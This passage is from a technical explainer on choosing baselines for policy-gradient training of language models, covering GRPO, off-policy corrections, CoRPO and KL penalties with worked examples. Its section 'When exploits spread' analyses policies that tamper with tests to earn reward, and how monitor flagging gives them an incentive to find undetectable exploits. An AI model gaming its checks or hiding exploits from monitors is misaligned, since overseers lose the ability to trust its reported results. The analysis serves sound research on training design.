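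Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) use this effect deliberately in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm is REINFORCE with an adjustable baseline V and no correction for off-policy sampling. They worked out which policy it converges to if μ stays fixed. The table applies their result to the three-answer example, with the starting policy (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) generating all the responses.

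| Baseline V | Final probability of A | Final probability of B | Final probability of C | Final expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

On-policy training with average updates would bring C's probability to 1 under all four baselines. In off-policy training, if no reward is below V, the final probabilities are proportional to μ(y) × (R(y) − V). With baseline 0, these products are 0 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.10 for C, so the final probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

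The critical value is the expected reward of the policy that generated the data, here 0.25. Arnal and colleagues prove that any lower baseline gives a policy at least as good as that one. At or above the critical value, the guarantee no longer holds and the final policy usually produces only one answer. (With a baseline of 0.25, B and C both remain only because 0.3 × 0.25 happens to equal 0.1 × 0.75.) In the last row, the policy no longer produces C, the best answer, so drawing new data from it would not bring C back.

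With a lower baseline, new data does help. When each round trains on data from the previous round's final policy, a baseline of 0 gives expected rewards of 0.70, 0.79 and 0.86 over three rounds, and the reward keeps rising towards 1. A very low baseline is safe but slow. With a baseline of −1, the expected reward is only 0.34 after the first round and 0.44 after the second.

For language models, Arnal and colleagues shift the baseline relative to each prompt's average reward, because prompts differ in difficulty. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives how such a shift divides the weight between right and wrong answers when rewards are 1 and 0. With the mean as the baseline, right and wrong answers have equal total weight at every success rate. If the baseline is 0.1 below the mean, then on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, right answers have a total weight of 0.30 and wrong answers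 0.20. On a prompt that it solves 10% of the time, the shifted baseline is zero, so wrong answers get no weight.

Lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding an imitation term. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) splits the lowered-baseline update into ordinary REINFORCE, with the group's mean reward as the baseline, and a term that makes all the older policy's responses more likely, whatever their rewards.

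*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports an off-policy comparison on mathematics in which asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%. Asymmetric REINFORCE did better on four benchmarks, including MATH500 (79.2% against 70.2%), but worse on AMC 2023 and both years of AIME.

### When negative weights are safe off-policy

Negative weights are especially dangerous in off-policy training, because training on a fixed dataset keeps pushing a response down however unlikely it has become, and its log-probability can fall without limit. In on-policy training, a response that becomes unlikely also stops appearing in the data, so training stops pushing it down. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on school mathematics with rewards of +1 and −1. With uncorrected REINFORCE,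 accuracy rose and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs were degenerate.

A baseline of −1 would prevent this, because wrong answers would get a weight of zero, but the model would learn nothing from them. Le Roux and colleagues instead multiply the update for a negatively weighted response by π/μ, capped at 1. If the response's probability has fallen to a tenth of what it was when the older policy generated it, the update shrinks to a tenth of its full size. Positively weighted responses keep their full weight.

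With this protection in place, the baseline mainly controls the balance between right and wrong answers. If a share p of the dataset is right, a baseline of c changes the effective share to

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)]

If half the answers in a dataset are right, a baseline of 0.6 gives the right answers an effective share of 20%. Using the dataset's mean reward as the baseline gives them an effective share of 50%, however many of its answers are right. Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline on two datasets, one with 10% right answers and one with 50%. In both, accuracy peaked at an effective share of about 10–20%.

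The best baseline in this experiment was therefore above the mean reward, while Arnal and colleagues recommend one below it. The two results are compatible because Le Roux and colleagues' method weakens the updates against responses that have already become unlikely. Training can then safely give more weight to failures by using a high baseline, which could otherwise destroy the policy.

### A baseline that leaves the best policy in place

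In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) require at minimum that the average update in off-policy training be zero at the optimal policy. Otherwise, training would move a policy that had reached the optimum away from it. They prove that, among updates of the usual form, only two kinds can meet this requirement. One weights each response by an exact correction for the whole response. The other adds a KL penalty and uses a baseline that, at the optimum, equals the optimal soft value, which is the highest expected reward, minus the penalty, that any policy can achieve.

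The three-answer example shows how the second kind works. With the starting policy as the reference model and a KL coefficient β of 0.5, the optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The penalized reward of a response is

R(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

and at the optimum this equals 0.384 for all three answers. With a baseline of 0.384, every weight is zero, so it makes no difference which policy generated the responses. With a baseline of 0.25, every weight would be +0.134, and training would pull the policy towards whichever policy generated them.

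The algorithm does not need the soft value in advance. At the optimum, all penalized rewards are equal, so their mean in any group is the soft value. The group mean can therefore serve as the baseline, as long as the algorithm averages the penalized rewards and not the raw ones. The argument also assumes that the policy's choices fully determine what happens next, which is true when a model adds tokens to a text but not when it acts in an environment that responds at random.

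Cao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to set the baseline slightly lower. With limited data, a policy may favour responses that look good only because the data contain few like them. Lowering the baseline adds an imitation term that counteracts this. Their guarantee then requires the data to cover only the policy used as the standard of comparison, rather than every policy the model could learn, as it would without the shift. The shift they use is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts.

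### Capped importance ratios

The exact correction for off-policy sampling is the importance ratio,

w(y | x) = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

If a response has a probability of 0.2 under the current policy and 0.1 under the policy that generated it, the ratio is 2 and its update counts double. Weighting updates by these ratios makes the average update the same as in on-policy training, so the baseline cancels again.

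A response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. If the current policy gives each token in a 1,000-token response 1% more probability than μ does, the response's ratio is about 21,000, and that response would dominate the update. Algorithms therefore cap large ratios, discard responses whose ratios fall outside a range, or clip the ratios to that range. Han and Hu show that after any of these changes, adding the same constant to every reward can change the average update.

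Suppose the starting policy in the three-answer example generated the responses, and the current policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The algorithm caps ratios at 2 and uses no baseline. The last two columns show the average change in each answer's preference at a learning rate of 1, first with the original rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, then with rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2.

| Answer | Exact ratio | Capped ratio | Change, original rewards | Change, 1 added to every reward |
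|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| B | 1.67 | 1.67 | +0.025 | +0.075 |
| C | 3 | 2 | +0.065 | −0.005 |

Adding 1 to every reward turns the small gain for C, the best answer, into a small loss, because the cap removes a third of C's updates and C loses more from this when rewards are larger. With exact ratios, C would gain 0.135 with or without the added 1.

Subtracting the mean reward cancels a constant added to every reward, because the mean rises by the same amount, but it does not undo the cap. With the average sampled reward of 0.25 as the baseline, C gains 0.0825 in both cases, which is still less than 0.135.

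Subtracting the group mean is enough when an algorithm uses one ratio for the whole response, but many algorithms use a separate ratio for each token to keep the numbers manageable. Clipping these ratios makes the average push at each position nonzero, and the averages add up over the response. The total varies between responses and can be correlated with the reward, so subtracting the group mean does not remove it. Han and Hu recommend also calculating the average clipped push over all possible next tokens and subtracting it at each position, a step called score centering.

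In PPO and GRPO, clipping also depends on the sign of the weight. With the common clip range of 0.2, a positively weighted token stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a negatively weighted one stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. A token with a ratio of 1.3 therefore has no effect if its weight is positive but full effect if its weight is negative. Because the baseline helps determine the sign, it affects which tokens the clipping removes.

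### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides the advantages in each group by the standard deviation of that group's rewards, so the scaling is the same within a group but differs between groups. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of p, the standard deviation is about √(p(1 − p)). At success rates of 50%, 10% and 1%, this is about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so dividing by it multiplies the advantages by about 2, 3.3 and 10.

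Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this changes the objective. Plain REINFORCE maximizes the average of p over all prompts, while GRPO comes close to maximizing the average of arcsin √p. For large groups, the reason is a standard derivative. Without the division, the average update for a prompt is ∇p. With it, the update becomes

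∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = 2 · ∇ arcsin √p

Raising the success rate on a prompt from 1% to 11% adds 0.24 to arcsin √p, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds only 0.10. GRPO therefore puts more emphasis on prompts that the policy almost never or almost always solves. Since arcsin √p keeps rising until p reaches 1, a policy that answers every prompt correctly would be ideal under both objectives. The difference between the objectives matters when getting better at some prompts makes the policy worse at others.

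When the right answer is uncertain, the division can change the ideal response to a single prompt. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. The expected reward is highest when the prediction equals the true probability.

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and a group contains an honest prediction of 0.7 and an overconfident one of 0.99. The honest prediction's advantage is −0.17 when the event happens, because 0.99 scores slightly higher, and +1.70 when it doesn't, because 0.99 scores far lower. Its average advantage is 0.7 × (−0.17) + 0.3 × 1.70, or about +0.39. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the two advantages into −1 and +1, which removes the difference in their sizes. The average is then 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1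 = −0.4, so training favours the overconfident prediction.

Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a small artificial task with 20 kinds of event. GRPO drove predictions to the lowest available value when the true probability was below one half, and to the highest when it was above. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The table gives the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

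| Method | Artificial task | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Accuracy barely differed between the methods because it depended only on whether a prediction was above or below 50%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Removing the division fixed the problem, which suggests that the division caused it, not the use of a group mean.

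### Which conditions hold in practice

Standard GRPO, as *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes it, departs from the conditions of the cancellation proof in several ways. It trains on responses from an older copy of the policy, clips the importance ratios and divides by the group's standard deviation. It also subtracts the KL penalty separately and uses the mean raw reward as its baseline, so it does not use Cao and colleagues' KL-based method.

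RLOO and Dr. GRPO avoid the division, but even with these methods, the training data is rarely exactly on-policy. Han and Hu explain that developers usually generate responses with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. Small numerical differences give the two slightly different token probabilities, even with identical parameters. Systems that generate responses while training continues also add a delay between generating a response and training on it.

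These departures may do little harm when the responses are recent, since the imitation term shrinks to zero as the two policies become the same. In Bereket and Leskovec's artificial task, making ten updates on each batch gave almost the same results as making one, even with very tight clipping. Reusing old responses many times is riskier, as the collapse in Le Roux and colleagues' experiment shows. The effect of dividing by the standard deviation does not go away with fresh data, and GRPO was just as overconfident in the artificial task when every update used new responses.

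## Relative and absolute standards of success

A group-mean baseline compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. If all of them are wrong but some are worse than others, the least bad ones get positive weights. A fixed pass mark gives every wrong answer a negative weight, but someone has to choose the mark, and the scores from many reward models have no obvious cutoff.

### The missing zero

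Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. The model learns scores r such that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Only the difference matters, so the training data cannot fix the zero. The zero can even differ between prompts, because people never compare answers to different questions. A score of 1 may then mean a good answer to one prompt and a poor answer to another. Subtracting the group mean removes any such constant, which is one reason relative baselines suit these models.

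A developer who wants an absolute standard has to choose separately the score that divides good outputs from bad. The crudest way is to read some outputs and pick a number. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) did this for two reward models in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. One model gave most responses scores between −5 and 5, and they counted anything below −5 as bad. The other's scores usually ranged from −10 to 10, and they chose −7. They set both thresholds low because nonsense and irrelevant answers also scored poorly without being harmful. Each threshold applies only to its own reward model, so a new reward model would need a new one.

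Another option is to score a reference answer to each prompt, such as one written by a person, and use its score as the pass mark. This cancels any amount added equally to the scores of all answers to a prompt, even if that amount differs between prompts, but the standard is only as good as the reference answer.

A third option is to collect labels that do contain a zero. Safe RLHF, a method published in 2023, trains a cost model C on two kinds of judgement: which of two responses is more harmful, and whether each response is harmful at all. If y₁ is the more harmful one, the training loss is

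−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(y₂))

with s equal to +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term depends only on the difference, as before. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it. Adding 2 to every cost would leave the first term alone, but it would move a safe response from −1 to +1 and raise that response's own term from 0.31 to 1.31.

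### CoRPO

Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, combine the two standards. Their method, Correctness Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), uses the baseline

b = max(pass mark, group mean)

While the policy does badly on a prompt, the baseline is the pass mark, so every failure gets a negative weight, with smaller penalties for near misses than for bad failures. Once the group mean exceeds the pass mark, the group mean becomes the baseline, so an acceptable answer gets a negative weight if the rest of its group did better. A fixed pass mark alone would keep rewarding acceptable answers throughout training.

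They trained Qwen3-8B to judge code. The model reads a programming problem and two solutions, and rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward depends on how much higher it rates the correct one. In one example it rated the correct solution −1 and the wrong one 1, which earned a reward of −1. The group mean was −1.125, so GRPO gave this failed judgement an advantage of +0.125. With a pass mark of 0, CoRPO gave it −1. (Seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would produce that mean, and GRPO would then give positive weights to seven failures out of eight.)

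Failures with a positive advantage were common early in training. They made up 18% of all responses in one early batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each.

The results were mixed. After training on code, GRPO scored 67.1 on code and CoRPO scored 65.5. On mathematics, which neither had trained on, GRPO scored 60.2 and CoRPO scored 61.7. CoRPO learned more slowly. Halfway through training, its pass@16 on hard coding problems (the share of problems on which at least one of 16 attempts is right) was 75.6%, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. GRPO then fell to 81.7%, and CoRPO finished at 80.9%.

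An earlier version of the study, which used ratings from 0 to 10, also tested a fixed pass mark without the group mean. The table converts its pass@16 percentages into numbers of solution pairs.

| Test | Pairs | GRPO | Fixed pass mark | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, one solution correct (as in training) | 196 | 170 | 166 | 166 |
| Code, both correct or both wrong | 98 | 68 | 77 | 74 |
| Mathematics, one solution correct | 157 | 126 | 131 | 128 |

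CoRPO led by two pairs in mathematics. Pass@16 is also an odd measure for this task, because a model that picked one of two solutions at random would be right at least once in 16 attempts on practically every pair. The measure therefore favours models whose judgements vary. The choice of baseline also mattered less than the rating scale. Moving from a ten-point scale to a four-point scale raised CoRPO's average accuracy on code from 37% to 56%.

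### Does the pass mark explain the difference?

Garg and Venkatesh argue that GRPO does worse outside its training domain because it reinforces failures. The cancellation proof is a problem for this argument, because a pass mark is a constant and therefore cancels out.

In the three-answer example, B became more likely on average even when a baseline of 1 gave it a negative weight every time. Likewise, CoRPO can guarantee that a failed answer never gets a positive weight, but that answer may still become more likely.

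CoRPO's baseline varies slightly with each response's own reward, which is part of the group mean. In a group of G responses, raising one response's reward by 1 raises the baseline by at most 1/G, so in a group of eight, that response's weight rises by between 7/8 and 1. On average, better responses therefore still get higher weights, and the gaps between them shrink by at most an eighth.

Clipping cannot explain the results either. Garg and Venkatesh made a single update on each batch of fresh responses, so there were no outdated probabilities to clip. They also used no KL penalty.

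Their filter is a more promising explanation. They discarded every group in which all rewards were equal. With the group mean as the baseline, such a group would contribute nothing even if it were kept. With a pass mark of 0, a group of eight rewards of −1 would have contributed eight negative weights, and the cancellation in the proof depends on those weights. Suppose rewards are +1 and −1 and the policy succeeds 10% of the time. Without the filter, the pass mark's average push towards success is 14% larger than the group mean's. With the filter, if the algorithm replaces discarded groups with mixed ones, the pass mark's push is 13% smaller. With only two reward levels the direction stays the same, so the filter mainly changes how much each prompt counts.

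The remaining explanation involves answers the policy did not produce. As in the gradient bandit, pushing one token down raises the others in proportion to their probabilities, so for a token with a probability of one in a million, each raise is tiny. On average, a large downward push balances these raises, but it comes only on the rare occasions when the policy samples the token. *Don't Let Gains FADE* points out that Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Tiny pushes then become steps of ordinary size, and the sign of the summed weights in the batch decides their direction. If the sum is negative, every token that the policy did not sample moves up together.

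Early in CoRPO's training, positive weights contributed only about 0.3 times as much to the loss as negative ones, while under GRPO the ratio stayed near 1. CoRPO also raised the probabilities of correct solutions fairly evenly, whereas GRPO mostly raised those that were already likely. So CoRPO may generalize slightly better because it keeps the policy more varied, which is not the benefit its name suggests. A term that directly rewards randomness might provide some of the same benefit.

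### Only successes, or only failures

If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, a model trained with a baseline of 0 learns only from its right answers, and one trained with a baseline of 1 learns only from its wrong ones. If only the average update mattered, both baselines would produce the same model.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each of 7,500 problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already strong at mathematics, and trained it on either the right responses or the wrong ones. They also tested Weighted-REINFORCE, which uses both, giving right answers a weight of +0.1 and wrong answers −1. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

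| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model whose outputs never received a positive weight during training came within a point of GRPO on single attempts at MATH. Training on right answers alone also improved single-attempt accuracy, but it left the model unable to solve some problems that the untrained model could solve in 256 tries. The AIME columns are less informative because the competition has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

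A small example shows how equal averages can lead to such different models. Suppose a problem has two right answers, P and Q, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.6. The table shows how one sampled answer changes the preferences for P and Q at a learning rate of 1.

| Answer drawn | Right answers only: P | Right answers only: Q | Wrong answers only: P | Wrong answers only: Q |
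|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (60%) | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| P (30%) | +0.7 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q (10%) | −0.3 | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +0.18 | +0.06 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

Training only on wrong answers always raises P and Q together, and it stops by itself once the policy stops making mistakes. Training only on right answers raises whichever of the two the policy happens to draw and lowers the other. Because this continues even after the mistakes have stopped, chance can eventually leave a single right answer. This is much like the committal behaviour of low baselines.

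Zhu and colleagues measured the same contrast in entropy, which fell quickly when they trained only on right answers and stayed near its starting level when they trained only on wrong ones. They attribute this to how lowering a wrong token's probability shifts that probability to alternatives that were already likely under the model, which helps only if those alternatives are good. Qwen3-4B was a favourable case because it can solve problems in a "thinking" mode, which they had switched off. Training on wrong answers raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets with thinking switched on, while training on right answers did not improve the score.

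Success-only training looks better in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which reports results for RAFT and RAFT++. RAFT samples several responses, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest. RAFT++ adds importance ratios and clipping. In this paper, REINFORCE uses rewards of +1 and −1 with no baseline. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

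| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds. Its entropy then fell to its lowest level and GRPO overtook it, but by only 0.2 points on the Qwen model. These scores average single attempts, so they would not show the loss of variety that Zhu and colleagues found at 256 attempts.

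Xiong and colleagues also investigated why GRPO beats REINFORCE. With the Llama model, dropping every prompt whose four responses were all wrong helped more than any other single change. They conclude that GRPO's main strength is that it implicitly removes such prompts. But this is hard to reconcile with another of their variants, which subtracts each prompt's mean reward. That variant also gives all-wrong groups a weight of zero, yet it did not improve the reward.

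Zhu and colleagues kept the prompts for which every sampled answer was wrong and still did well, perhaps because their models were stronger at mathematics. When training makes one wrong answer less likely in a weak model, much of the probability may go to other wrong answers.

### Comparing the weightings

*Don't Let Gains FADE* compares these methods on one scale for pass/fail rewards. If a policy solves a prompt with probability p, a baseline of b gives right answers a total weight of p(1 − b) and wrong answers (1 − p)b. The table shows these totals for a prompt that the policy solves 25% of the time.

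| Method | Baseline | Total for right answers | Total for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Group mean | 0.25 | +0.1875 | −0.1875 |
| CoRPO, pass mark 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 0.91 | +0.025 | −0.75 |
| Wrong answers only | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |

Weighted-REINFORCE also multiplies everything by 1.1. As with asymmetric REINFORCE, moving the baseline changes the balance between right and wrong answers by different amounts on different prompts, which makes it difficult to tell what caused a result. To isolate the effect of this balance, *Don't Let Gains FADE* starts from the group-mean advantage and divides only the negative weights by δ. With δ = 0.5, wrong answers count double on every prompt.

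In training on competitive programming, entropy collapsed when δ was above 1 and rose when it was below 1. Too much weight on failures caused a different breakdown in the 7-billion-parameter model, in which the updates began to point in nearly the same direction whatever the prompt. The table gives this model's results, again as percentages of problems solved.

| Weighting | Code, 1 attempt | Code, 100 attempts | AIME 2024, 1 attempt |
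|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 32.6 |
| Right answers only | 29.4 | 55.8 | not reported |
| Group mean (Dr. GRPO) | 37.4 | 62.5 | 37.9 |
| Wrong answers count double | 35.7 | 60.5 | 43.1 |

Doubling the penalties slightly reduced performance on code but improved it in mathematics, which was not part of the reinforcement learning. CoRPO showed the same pattern. The margins of error are wide, at about ±5 points for AIME, so the agreement between the two studies is suggestive at best. The poor result from using only right answers is clearer, but the training used responses up to 30 updates old, so this is not a clean test of on-policy baselines.

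The recommended approach is to start with equal totals and add weight to failures only if entropy falls too far. The FADE method automates this by lowering δ, to no less than 0.3, when entropy drops below a target. It scored 40.7% on code with a single attempt and 68.2% with 100 attempts, though it also shifts weight between easy and hard prompts. Higher entropy makes tokens more random, but across the weightings it did not go with more varied solutions, and the relation was if anything negative.

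### Not all failures are alike

A pass mark groups all failures together, but a model can learn more from some failures than from others. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that they learned more from plausible wrong answers than from implausible ones. Training on right answers alone barely lowered the probability of the plausible wrong ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this by training a separate model to produce wrong answers with convincing reasoning, for use as negative examples.

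Training on failed solutions can improve a model. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 long solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. The resulting model beat the instruction-tuned version by 31.67% on AIME 2024 and fell only 5–10% short of a model trained on the same number of correct solutions. The wrong solutions contained useful habits, such as checking a step and trying another approach. They came from a dataset of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, so the result doesn't show that a model gains from imitating its own failures. It does count against the premise that reinforcing a failed answer is always a mistake. If a grader's partial credit reflects real progress, giving the best failure a positive weight may help a policy that mostly fails.

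### When the peers are bad on purpose

A relative standard is much riskier when the comparison group is not a fair sample of what the policy does. Zhao and colleagues wanted to make rare harmful outputs even rarer. Ordinary reinforcement learning stops helping at some point because the policy hardly ever produces such outputs, so training has almost none to penalize. They therefore trained a second model to find low-scoring responses that the policy might still give.

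The first approach was to apply REINFORCE to the bad samples, with their average reward as the baseline. Suppose two bad samples score −6 and −4. Their average is −5, so the second gets an advantage of +1, and training makes this bad response more likely because it scored above that average. The policy quickly learned to produce low-scoring outputs.

The baseline's effect does not cancel here, because the samples come from a different distribution. A higher baseline fixes the problem. If the policy's own responses average 2, using 2 as the baseline gives the samples weights of −8 and −6 instead of −1 and +1. Subtracting 7 from each weight adds an equal downward push to all the bad samples. Zhao and colleagues found that using the policy's expected reward as the baseline worked about as well as pushing every sample down, and they adopted the simpler rule alongside ordinary REINFORCE on the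 policy's own responses.

They tested the combination on a tiny model that completed the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. PPO and REINFORCE lowered this probability quickly, but then it levelled off. The combination kept lowering it, with almost no loss of average reward. With models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, it also gave a better trade-off between average reward and bad outputs.

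### When exploits spread

Using the group mean as a baseline can also penalize good answers. Suppose honest attempts at a coding task score 0.4 because they pass some of the tests, and an exploit scores 1 by tampering with the tests. With one exploit in a group of eight, the mean is 0.475 and each honest answer gets a weight of −0.075. With six exploits, the mean is 0.85 and each honest answer gets −0.45. An honest answer's weight is −0.6 times the share of exploits, so its penalty grows as exploits spread, even though the answer is no worse.

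CoRPO would not help, because it can only raise the baseline. A fixed pass mark of 0.3 would give honest answers +0.1 in both groups, but it would give exploits +0.7. If a policy exploits the tests 75% of the time, one average update at a learning rate of 1 would reduce its share of honest answers from 25% to about 21% under either baseline. No choice of baseline can correct this problem, because the fault is in the reward.

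If a monitor flags exploits, the developer can score them as failures or remove them from the group. The table shows the resulting weights with a group-mean baseline.

| Treatment | Honest, 1 exploit in 8 | Exploit, 1 in 8 | Honest, 6 exploits in 8 | Exploit, 6 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, score 1 | −0.075 | +0.525 | −0.45 | +0.15 |
| Flagged and scored 0 | +0.05 | −0.35 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
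| Flagged and removed | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Scoring exploits as failures makes them less likely and honest answers more likely. Removing exploits keeps honest answers from being compared with them but doesn't discourage the exploits, so it does little to stop a policy that already cheats most of the time. But removal keeps the standard for honest work intact. If the two honest answers in the last group scored 0.6 and 0.2, scoring the exploits as failures would give both a positive weight (+0.5 and +0.1), while removing the exploits would give them +0.2 and −0.2.

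In Xiong and colleagues' Llama experiment, dropping all-wrong groups worked better than penalizing them, but those groups contained ordinary mistakes, and the penalties were applied without a baseline. Exploits differ because the policy can learn to hide them. If the monitor catches only three of the six exploits, scoring those three as failures lowers the mean to 0.475 and raises each missed exploit's advantage to +0.525, from +0.15 with no monitor. Removing the three instead gives each missed exploit +0.24. Penalizing detected exploits discourages them more strongly than removing them does, but it also gives the policy a larger incentive to find exploits that the monitor can't detect.

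## The penalty for moving away from a reference model

When a reward is faulty, no baseline can stop training from pushing the policy towards the outputs that the reward overrates. Many developers therefore also charge the policy for moving away from a reference model that they already trust. The objective becomes

J(π) = expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where J is the quantity that training maximizes. The coefficient β works as a price, since one unit of KL divergence costs β units of reward.

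### The target distribution

With no penalty, the ideal policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. With the penalty, it spreads its probability over several answers, and a little algebra gives the exact proportions. Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into a single sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · {R(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]}

The reward R equals β · log exp(R / β), so the expression in braces equals −β · log [π / (π_ref · exp(R / β))]. The products π_ref · exp(R / β) do not add up to one, but dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

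π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z

Z = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

In terms of π*, the objective is

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the target distribution, and its score, β log Z, is the soft value. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar short proof and credits the result for language models to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022). DPO starts from the same formula.

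### The soft value as a threshold

Dividing the target by the reference model and taking the logarithm gives

log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = (R(x, y) − β · log Z) / β

An answer therefore becomes more likely than under the reference model exactly when its reward exceeds β log Z. The table shows the three-answer example, with the starting policy as the reference model.

| β | Threshold, β log Z | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
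|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.261 | 0.569 | 0.315 | 0.116 | 0.273 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.312 | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.199 | 0.380 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 0.384 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 0.532 | 0.297 |
| 0.2 | 0.590 | 0.031 | 0.191 | 0.777 | 0.873 | 1.415 |
| 0.1 | 0.772 | 0.0003 | 0.020 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 2.181 |

B scores 0.5 throughout. At β = 1, the threshold is 0.312 and B's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.36. At β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.590 and B's probability falls to 0.19. The direction changes at a β of about 0.279, where the threshold equals B's score and its probability is unchanged after training. So although β has nothing to do with B, it can entirely determine whether training makes B more or less likely.

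The threshold falls towards the reference model's mean reward (here 0.25) as β grows, and rises towards the best available reward (here 1) as β shrinks. Adding a constant to every reward raises the threshold by the same amount but doesn't change the target, so the reward model's zero point can be arbitrary. But doubling every reward has the same effect on the target as halving β, so a β of 0.1 may keep the model close to the reference with one reward model and let it move far away with another.

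Unlike the group mean, which rises as the policy improves, the soft value stays fixed unless the trainer resets the reference model. Trainers rarely know the soft value's size, because Z is a sum over every possible response, but they can train the policy without it.

### How the penalty changes individual updates

An algorithm can maximize the objective by weighting each answer by its penalized reward (the expression in braces above). Differentiating the log ratio also adds −β · ∇ log π to each update, but this term averages to zero, as does the contribution of a constant baseline.

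Suppose β is 1 and training has raised B's probability too far, so that the policy now gives A a probability of 0.2, B 0.6 and C 0.2. Their mean penalized reward is 0.165, which is the baseline used in the last column.

| Answer | Current probability | Target probability | Reward | Penalized reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.439 | 0 | +1.10 | +0.93 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.362 | 0.5 | −0.19 | −0.36 |
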